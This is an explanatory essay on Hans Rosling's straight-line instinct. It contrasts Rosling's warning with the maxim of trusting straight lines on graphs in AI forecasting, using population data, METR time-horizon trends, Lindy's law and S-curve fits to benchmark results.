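# Rosling's straight-line instinct and the extrapolation of AI progress

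## What is the straight-line instinct?

The straight-line instinct is Hans Rosling's name for the habit of assuming that a trend will continue in a straight line. Rosling, a Swedish professor of international health, described it in *Factfulness* (2018), which he wrote with his son Ola Rosling and his daughter-in-law Anna Rosling Rönnlund. The book is about why most people's picture of the world is out of date and too gloomy, and the straight-line instinct is the third of its ten "instincts". Rosling warned against the habit, but many people who forecast AI give what sounds like the opposite advice, to trust straight lines on graphs.

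The three authors also founded Gapminder, a Stockholm foundation that teaches people about global statistics. Gapminder's *The Straight Line Instinct* reduces the chapter to a rule of thumb, which is to notice when you are assuming that a line will continue straight and to remember that such lines are rare in reality. Its example is a baby, who typically grows about 17 centimetres in the first six months. Parents don't expect that pace to continue, which would make the child more than six metres tall at age eighteen.

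### World population

Rosling's main example, the number of children in the world, is less obvious. At a conference in Norway in 2013, he showed teachers a graph of that number up to the present, with three possible lines continuing to 2100. Two kept climbing, while the third, the UN's forecast, stayed level at about 2 billion. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling (2018) report in their online notes to the book that only 7 of the 81 teachers (9%) picked the UN's forecast. Random guessing would have given 33%.

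Eighty-one people at one conference are a small sample, and the straight-line instinct may not be the main reason they went wrong. *Things are Getting Better*, a commentary on a statistics education site, agrees that extrapolation would lead people to choose the climbing lines. But it gives more weight to decades of news about a population explosion, and the quiz can't separate the two explanations.

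In the 2017 edition of the UN figures behind the quiz, the number of children under 15 is 1.98 billion in 2017 and 1.96 billion in 2100, with a low peak in between. The same forecast had the total population growing by billions, with the increase coming from people aged 15 and over.

The number of births depends on how many women are of childbearing age and how many babies each has. Worldwide, the average woman had about 5 children in 1950 and about 2.5 in 2017. There were more mothers, but each had fewer babies, and eventually the two changes roughly cancelled out and the number of children stopped growing. The number of adults kept growing because the older age groups came from a time when far fewer children were born and survived. As people in those small groups die, larger groups take their place.

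Made-up round numbers show the mechanism. Suppose that everybody lives to exactly 75, and that from now on there are always 2 billion children. Every fifteen years each group moves down one row (figures in billions):

| Age | Now | After 15 years | After 30 years | After 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15–29 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30–44 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 45–59 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
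| 60–74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The population rises by 3 billion without any increase in the number of children, then stops growing. Rosling called this the "fill-up"; demographers call it demographic momentum. Longer lives also add some older people. In the UN's 2017 forecast, adults aged 15 to 74 made up 69% of the coming increase, people aged 75 and over made up 30%, and children made up 1%.

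The UN's latest projection, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), has the world's population growing from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80% probability that the population will peak within this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier. The UN's projection for 2100 has also dropped by 700 million in ten years, according to *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), a press release published by Scoop. In July 2026, Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) still reported the same peak, with the population now at 8.3 billion. Population growth is therefore levelling off somewhat earlier than demographers had thought likely.

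Rosling based this forecast on a cause, rather than on the idea that lines usually bend. In *Factfulness*, a set of reading notes on the book, Dziuban summarizes the argument that parents choose smaller families once they see their children survive and no longer need them for work, and once women have schooling and access to contraceptives. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling caution that no single cause explains the fall in family size in every country. But the fall was visible in the birth figures long before the total population showed any sign of levelling off.

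### Other shapes

The rest of the chapter describes several kinds of curves. Most of its graphs have income rather than time on the horizontal axis. Gapminder sorts people into four income levels, from Level 1 (under $2 a day) to Level 4 (over $32 a day), and examines how something changes from one level to the next.

Some things do follow a straight line, such as spending on recreation. Vaccination and fridge ownership follow an "S-bend". According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, these are rare on Level 1, spread quickly on Level 2, and then flatten off because almost everybody has them. The number of babies per woman follows a "slide", which starts high among the poorest and then drops steeply to a low plateau. A "hump" rises and then falls. Athenarium's *Instincts, mega-misconceptions, and antidotes* cites the book's example of bad teeth, which become more common when people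 can first afford sweets and less common when they can afford dentists. Other things follow "doubling lines", such as *E. coli* bacteria, which double in number every 15 to 20 minutes in a laboratory.

Gapminder's *Straight lines, S-bends, slides, and humps* concedes that very few countries follow these lines exactly. The graphs mostly compare incomes, so they are better evidence that many shapes exist than that a given trend over time is about to change course.

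### When the line is too shallow

The chapter also has a story about the opposite mistake, which From the Heart of Europe's *Factfulness, by Hans Rosling* quotes. In 2014 Rosling was following the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and researchers had just used all the case data to project new infections to the end of October. The daily number of new cases was going up 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 rather than 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, because each patient infected two more people on average. It doubled every three weeks, which Rosling called "scary".

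He made the same point at the time with toy blocks in the video *The Future of Ebola if Not Stopped Now*. Rosling compares a disease that grows steadily and reaches 7 in the seventh month with one that doubles monthly and reaches 64. With the second, he explains, waiting two months to act means needing four times the resources.

The same instinct leads people to expect too many children and too few Ebola patients. A forecaster who knows only to beware of straight lines therefore can't tell whether to move a forecast up or down. In both of Rosling's cases, the answer came from knowing what drove the numbers, which was family size for children and infections per patient for Ebola. Ebola cases would keep doubling only as long as each patient infected two others, and the purpose of acting was to change that.

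### Is it an instinct?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the kind of mistake made with Ebola, which they call "exponential growth bias". An exponential trend grows by the same multiple in each period, like Rosling's doubling line, while a linear trend grows by the same amount.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. That experiment partly tested how well people had followed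 the news. The third is a cleaner test because everyone received the current number of cases and the doubling time before guessing the number 15 days ahead. People who first estimated the numbers at three-day intervals gave final estimates 173% higher than people who estimated only the final number.

Older laboratory work suggests that people extrapolate exponential growth as a very shallow curve rather than strictly a straight line. When subjects continue a rising series of numbers, they multiply, but by too little. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe this with a formula. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people behave as if the factor were α·e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. If a quantity doubles at each step, a person with α at 1 and β at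 0.2 treats the doubling as growth of about 15%, and after ten steps expects the quantity to have grown 4-fold, when it has really grown 1,024-fold.

Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the error even when people were paid for correct answers, and among people with more mathematical training. Knowing about the error doesn't prevent it either. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which 83% of subjects in one group and 91% in another expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, and then underestimated it themselves.

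But the straight-line instinct also varies with circumstances, more than the word "instinct" suggests. In the second experiment by Lammers and colleagues, a three-sentence reminder that cases keep doubling reduced it. Conservatives showed it more strongly than liberals. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that it shrank considerably when the numbers fell instead of rising. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extended trends that really were straight precisely and largely without bias.

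This evidence supports the claim that people commonly make a sizeable error in judging fast growth. It does little to show whether the error is inborn, and none of these experiments tests the mistake in the population quiz, which is to assume that a line will keep climbing after the cause of its rise has gone. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling themselves write that the instincts "only describe our hypothesis" about how people commonly go wrong.

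### Four curves from the same start

Suppose a quantity stands at 1 today and at about 2 a year from now. Many different curves fit those two points. It could be a linear trend that adds 1 every year, or an exponential trend that doubles every year. Or it could be an S-curve, which starts out almost exponentially, slows down, and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. For a quantity that starts at 1 and at first nearly doubles every year, it is

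N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−t))

where t is the time in years and K is the ceiling. Here are the four possibilities, with two different ceilings for the S-curve:

| Year | Linear | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 7 | 8 | 56.4 | 113.6 | 128 |
| 10 | 11 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

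By year 4 an observer can rule out the linear trend, but the other three are still close together. With measurements that are off by a few percent, nobody could tell a ceiling of 1,000 from no ceiling at all. Yet by year 10, the trend with no ceiling is twice as high as the one with a ceiling of 1,000 and eleven times as high as the one with a ceiling of 100.

The reason is that a logistic curve's proportional growth rate is the starting rate times (1 − N/K), where N/K is the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is still 99% of its starting value, and growth looks exponential. At half the ceiling, the rate has halved and the curve reaches its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. This happens after about 6.6 years with the ceiling at 100, and after almost exactly 10 years with the ceiling at 1,000. In the second case, an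 observer would see the curve get steeper for a whole decade before it began to flatten.

Most real growth probably has a ceiling. Schonger and Sele (2021) remark in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all of the processes people call exponential run into limited capacity, so a logistic model may fit the long run better. But the early data look much the same whether the ceiling is 100 or 100 million.

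Whether a trend looks straight also depends on the chart's scale. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and an exponential trend curves upward. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 512 to 1,024. A quantity that doubles every year therefore climbs the same distance every year, which makes a straight line. If N = a·b^t, then log N = log a + t·log b, a line with slope log b. The linear trend in the table gets less steep on this scale, because it doubles in its first year but grows by only 10% in its tenth. An S-curve looks nearly straight at first and then flattens towards its ceiling.

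Gapminder's charts put income on a logarithmic scale, which Rosling called a doubling scale, and Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling defend the practice in their notes: "It's not a mistake, it's not cheating." Someone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore predicting a doubling line, one of the shapes Rosling wanted people to remember when they were tempted to assume a straight one.

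## What does "trust straight lines on graphs" mean, and why do people believe it?

To "trust straight lines on graphs" is to forecast AI progress by extending its regular trends unless there is a specific reason to expect a change. Most of these trends are straight only on a logarithmic scale, so people who follow the maxim usually expect repeated doubling and avoid the mistake Rosling described with Ebola. To judge how long the doubling would last, Rosling looked for its cause, whereas people who follow the maxim presume that it will continue even if nobody fully understands it.

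### Where the advice comes from

Several writers have given the advice in similar words. The blogger Scott Alexander gave an early version in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018). He was discussing four economists' finding that the number of transistors on a chip had kept growing by about 35% a year, a trend known as Moore's law, while the number of researchers working on chips had grown eighteenfold since 1971. Somebody objected that progress must stall once the world runs out of people to turn into researchers. Alexander answered that the "Gods Of Straight Lines" tend to beat common sense. He pointed out that predicting in 1970 that a chip would hold a million transistors within 20 years would have sounded absurd, but the prediction would have been right. He admitted that trends do change and that Moore's law already seemed to be slowing.

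Alexander's essay of the following year, *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs*, asks whether a clean-air law achieved anything if pollution fell just as fast before the law as after it. It doesn't offer forecasting advice. Alexander suggests that people may keep some trends straight, much as a thermostat keeps a temperature steady. Chipmakers expect transistors to shrink at a certain pace, so they spend more when they fall behind and ease off when they get ahead. That would explain how a trend can be smoother than the discoveries behind it, but only while the problems stay small enough for people to correct.

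Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to AI in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Axios put "Trust the trendlines" first in its list of takeaways from the essay. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner wrote that AI models could plausibly do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". His two main lines were compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and the efficiency of the algorithms. Each was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, so together they multiply "effective compute" by about ten every year.

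At that pace, four years of growth would be a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's headline figure for four years was 100,000, which is only one gridline higher on a logarithmic chart but would require either a fifth year or faster growth.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published a blog post in September 2025 called "Failing to understand the exponential, again". The listing for a podcast interview with him, *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, calls the post viral and says he expects AI progress to be fast but smooth, without a sudden jump.

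*Straight lines on graphs*, by Joel Becker, gives the fullest description of the view as a habit of mind. Becker works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. He starts by assuming that AI's abilities all improve at a similar rate, doubling every three to seven months, even though some are far ahead of others. For example, AI may be much worse at operating a computer by sight than at competitive programming, but be improving about as fast at both. Becker doesn't think the assumption is literally true, but he finds it a helpful starting point. One of his readers quotes Gordon Moore's remark that people had come to use "Moore's law" for almost anything about semiconductors that "when plotted on semi-log paper approximates a straight line". Semi-log paper has one logarithmic axis.

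### Learning from bad guesses

Becker says that most people, including those who now trust the lines, start out suspicious of them, and that argument rarely changes their minds. They guess what AI will do next, see that the lines predicted it better, and eventually have the intuition "beaten into them". He calls his post mostly illustrative and doesn't expect it to persuade anyone.

Other forecasters describe similar experiences. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee writes that the predictions they made on 14 January about AI's software skills in 2026 already felt much too conservative by February.

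But a forecast that turns out too low doesn't prove that a straight line would have been right. Aschenbrenner cites MATH, a test of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022, and the actual score, about 50%, was far above the top of their range. Yet extending the trend would have led to the same mistake. The researchers who created MATH had warned that, if scaling trends continued, bigger budgets and bigger models would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning.

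Growth also outpaced the straight line on METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that METR predicts an AI system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. Extending the old line for two years would have given a 9-fold increase, while the new rate gives a 100-fold one. People have learned from experience to raise their forecasts, but this supports the maxim less than it first seems to. Testing the maxim would require comparing recorded forecasts with lines chosen in advance.

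### When one technology replaces another

Another argument is that the overall trend continues even though each technology follows an S-curve and eventually runs into limits. When one technology is exhausted, a new one takes over.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander uses the airspeed record as his example. The record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits, then moved to a better one. The last, which Alexander identifies as ramjets, reached a maximum of about 3,500 km/h. The record still stands because nobody had enough economic or political reason to build a successor.

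This shows how a trend can continue after the technologies behind it are replaced, and how that series of replacements ends. Alexander says a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of ramjets, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step.

Alexander applies the argument to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026. Some sceptics think large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, cannot match human intelligence without a major new idea. He replies that the field has already had several such ideas, from deep learning around 2010 to the transformer, the design behind LLMs, in 2017. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try proposals they already have, after which progress would resume from where it stopped, at the same rate.

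Some evidence supports this. In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner warned that the labs were running out of internet text to train on, and that progress would plateau "without something new". Something new came that year, when labs began to release models that reason at length before they answer. But time horizons then grew faster than before, so the example is better evidence that a successor will turn up than that the slope will stay the same. The labs also have to be able to afford the search. Transistor counts rose steadily only because the industry kept adding researchers, and the airspeed record stopped rising when nobody would fund the next engine.

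### Lindy's law

Alexander proposes that forecasters who don't know what drives a trend use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it already has.

The reasoning is that today is probably not a special moment in the trend's life. Suppose that a trend has lasted t years so far, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point between its beginning and its end. The trend will last at least s more years only if today falls within the first t/(t + s) of its life. The probability of that is t/(t + s), so

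chance of a change within s years = 1 − t/(t + s)

Alexander explains the idea with geysers. If a geyser last erupted 10 minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption in the next hour (1 − 10/70). If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in a billion.

Alexander notes that most people date AI's "scaling era" from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance of a change within two more years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The median wait is seven years, because the chance reaches 50% when the additional time equals the trend's current age. Alexander writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but that is true only of the median. The mean under this formula is infinite, since a few trends last enormously long.

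The answer depends heavily on the starting date:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within 2 years | Chance within 5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 24% | 16 years |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 years | 18% | 36% | 9 years |
| 2019, the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 7 years |
| 2024, faster growth in time horizons | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 2 years |

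Each of these dates is defensible. The last one depends on whether the trend really changed in 2024, and Becker isn't convinced that AI progress in general sped up. He suspects that METR's tasks increasingly resemble the ones that labs train their models on. He also thinks the apparent change could be luck, since there are only about 20 useful data points, though that becomes less plausible as more data come in. So two people can agree on the rule and the data and still disagree about whether the chance of a change by 2028 is 22% or 50%.

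The formula also doesn't distinguish a plateau from a speed-up, and the apparent change in 2024 was a speed-up. The chance of a slowdown is therefore only some unknown part of the 22%. Alexander uses the rule against people who are sure that AI will level off soon, and it works well enough for that. But it gives just as little support to anyone who is sure that progress will stay on its present line for a decade.

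Alexander offers the rule only for cases of "true ignorance", and says that understanding the process is better. His older Slate Star Codex essay *1960* shows why. For most of history, the time the world economy took to double had been shrinking along a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early 21st century. By Lindy's law, an economist in 1950 should have expected such an old trend to last for thousands of years more. But a doubling time of zero means an infinite economy, so the trend had to break within decades, and the essay dates the break to 1960. One miss doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but it does show how much a forecaster can gain by asking what the line would imply if it continued.

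### Plateaus that came too early

Alexander's main evidence against predicting a plateau is three cases in which forecasters predicted one too soon. In the AI case, a Wharton team fitted an S-curve to METR's data. The other two are about solar power and birth rates.

The solar forecasts come from the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, which Alexander wrongly attributes to a "World Energy Organization". He says that each year the forecasters saw a lot of new solar power and expected installations to level off, but the growth continued at the same rate.

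Alexander describes a chart of UN birth-rate forecasts for countries where birth rates had been falling steadily. In one edition after another, the UN predicted that the fall was about to slow down, and it didn't. He accepts that birth rates have to flatten eventually, and says this may have happened in South Korea last year, while rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. The UN's own revisions fit his account, since it has lowered its population projection for 2100 and now considers a peak this century much more likely than it did a decade ago. Overestimating future birth rates would lead to revisions like these, but the population totals alone can't show how much of the change came from that error.

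Rosling's main example and Alexander's are both about population. The teachers in Rosling's quiz extended a straight line when they predicted that the number of children would keep growing, but falling birth rates had already stopped that growth. The UN's forecasters knew birth rates were falling but expected them to level off too soon. Extending the straight line would have improved their forecasts, at least for a while, though that line must also bend eventually because a birth rate can't fall below zero.

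Alexander chose his cases because the forecasters were wrong in the same direction. The cases are good evidence that experts sometimes predict a plateau too early, but they can't show how often this happens or how often people make the opposite mistake. His 2018 transistor example has the same problem, since people remember Moore's law because it lasted so long.

### What will the AI be able to do?

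Even when a line correctly predicts a measurement, people may not learn what they want to know from it. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that extending a steady line for another year or two often works. But they give the example of a line that shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. People would have to build the AI to find out which level of perplexity goes with which level of skill at chess, or which level would make an AI dangerous enough to kill everyone.

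Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had made a similar complaint about Aschenbrenner's chart. The chart showed effective compute on one side and human abilities on the other, rising from those of a preschooler to those of a smart high-schooler and then an AI researcher. In *AGI by 2027?*, Marcus called the relation between the two scales arbitrary, pointing out that GPT-4 was better than a smart high-schooler at some things and worse at others. He also thought in June 2024 that progress had already fallen behind the chart, but later results did not bear that out.

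One reply is to choose a measure whose values are meaningful on their own. A time horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person a working day, which is easier to interpret than a perplexity score. This only partly solves the problem. A note published by METR (2026), written by one of the researchers behind the measure, warns that many people overstate its precision and that it is not the length of time an AI can work independently. Time horizons also vary greatly with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that they are around 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's own tasks, and describes well over 100 times as plausible. Its writer had expected about 4 times. So a forecaster could predict METR's trend line perfectly and still be badly wrong about when AI will be able to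 do a particular job.

In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, the AI theorist Cole Wyeth objected to a different step in the argument, the use of METR's graph to support predictions of human-level AI before 2030. He thought the line had too few points on it. He also pointed out that METR's own extrapolation reached month-long tasks (167 working hours) only between late 2028 and early 2031. He thought important new ideas take at least a month of work, so he read the line as suggesting human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. To get an earlier date, people had to assume that AI would speed up AI research and bend the line upward. Wyeth wrote that this might be true, but that it was "no longer a straight-lines-on-graphs argument".

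His main target was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives before 2030. Its authors replied in the comments that they had almost finished the scenario before METR's paper appeared, and that they had given separate reasons for expecting a speed-up. One had even felt slightly relieved by METR's graph. The two sides therefore largely agreed that the scenario's dates weren't based on the straight line alone.

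In 2026 Wyeth added a note to the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!", without specifying what he was wrong about. By then he had lost a bet about task lengths to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, and he now considers very short timelines more likely than not. He says METR's measure wasn't the main reason he changed his mind. His concession therefore covers his forecast and his doubts about the trend. He hasn't withdrawn the argument that a forecast of acceleration needs evidence beyond a straight line, although the steeper line since 2024 reaches one-month tasks sooner and so leaves less need to assume acceleration.

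## How have straight lines and S-curves fared on AI benchmarks?

Scores on most AI benchmarks have to level off eventually because they are percentages. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and scores would have flattened there however fast the models were improving.

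AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments, rose most of the way from 0% to 100% in eight months. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Going from 1% to 70.3% takes about six doublings, and another half a doubling would bring the score to 100%. Exponential growth in scores therefore has almost no room left on the standard setup and none on the adapted one.

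### How METR builds the time horizon

METR's time horizon has no such ceiling. David Rein, who helped develop it, explains on AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that an ordinary benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to track progress over many years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

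METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of several files probably contains a password, take seconds. Writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes. One of the hard tasks, repairing a neural network after somebody has scrambled part of it, takes about eight hours.

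Each AI model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The formula can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. With a two-hour horizon and β at 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

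Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The S-curve in the formula above describes how one AI model performs on tasks of different lengths, so it isn't evidence about whether progress over time will level off.

The formula does show how the same progress can look different on two charts. Suppose that a benchmark contains only one-hour tasks, that β is 1, and that the time horizon keeps doubling:

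| Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 11% |
| 15 minutes | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 33% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 89% |

The time horizon grows exponentially throughout, while the benchmark score follows an S-curve with its inflection point at 50%. METR avoids the score's ceiling by using tasks of many lengths, but this works only while some tasks are still too hard for the best models.

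### Which straight line?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear one. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, the long-run trend stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper. The table gives the doubling times, with the yearly growth they imply in brackets:

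| AI models released | Original 170 tasks | Expanded 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

A forecaster must therefore choose both a starting date and a set of tasks. For models released since 2024, the new tasks alone raised the estimated growth in time horizons from 10-fold to 17-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Using them lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

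Errors in the human times affect the slope of the trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertain timings and failed human attempts, and finds that the doubling time never moves by more than 10%. A systematic timing error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the whole line moves up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR tended to give the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

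### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, the Wharton team whose forecast Alexander criticized, argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

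The S-curve fitted those 15 models closely, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Those figures correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimizing squared error in minutes, the same measure they used to compare the two curves. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts equally for every model. In squared minutes, a 10% miss counts for about 300 on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, and only 0.3 on GPT-4, whose horizon is about 5 minutes, so the newest models dominate the score. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's line has two, and Ge and colleagues tested both only on data used to fit them. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

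Later models provide a better test because the S-curve implies a ceiling. METR originally estimated 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the curve's inflection point. That point is halfway to the ceiling, so the ceiling would be about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. This figure is calculated from METR's estimates, and the team did not propose it. As a check, a logistic curve with this ceiling and a suitable steepness comes within four minutes of METR's original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

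Three later models from Anthropic had longer horizons:

| AI model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (expanded tasks) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | at least 4.7 |

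In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction. A full 20% cut would reduce the figure for Opus 4.5 from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 16 minutes, still above the ceiling. The estimate for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

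METR published its first Opus 4.5 estimate on 19 December 2025, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, more than seven weeks before the paper's date of 9 February. The estimate was 40% above the implied ceiling, but its wide interval included the ceiling, so it couldn't have ruled out the S-curve. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper.

The change of tasks complicates the comparison. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the expanded tasks, and raising the simple S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at 5.3 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate is more than twice that, although some of METR's alternative analyses bring it down to just over 5 hours. Mythos Preview is firmer evidence that the curve flattened too early, because even the bottom of its interval is well above the raised ceiling.

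METR's long-run line also gave forecasts that were too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 3 hours for February 2026, almost the same as the S-curve's forecast. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that month. The line would have reached 12 hours around April 2027, and the S-curve would never have reached it. A steeper line would have done better. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, though only six data points supported this. Those rates give between 5 and 15 hours for February 2026.

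The METR employee whose forecasts soon felt too conservative had faced the same choice. According to Planned Obsolescence, the old growth rate implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more.

### A product of S-curves

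Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. Their simple S-curve supports this, since it fitted the same historical data but produced a completely different forecast. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible.

They put more theoretical weight on a second formula, which treats an AI model's time horizon as the product of two abilities:

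h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the base model's ability, r is the ability added by training it to reason at length, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and r counts only for models that reason. The team put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

Ge and colleagues prove a result about a simplified version, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. On a logarithmic scale, the product's growth rate is the sum of its parts' growth rates. While every part is still in its early stage, the product grows exponentially. Each time a part levels off, the product loses that part's contribution to its growth, and after the last inflection point it levels off too. Exponential growth continues only if new parts are added. Alexander's argument about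 successive technologies has much the same structure, but he expects new ones to keep arriving, while Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

This second forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026. METR's original series ended with Mythos Preview in May 2026, before the two diverge, so the figures that count against the simple S-curve don't test the second forecast.

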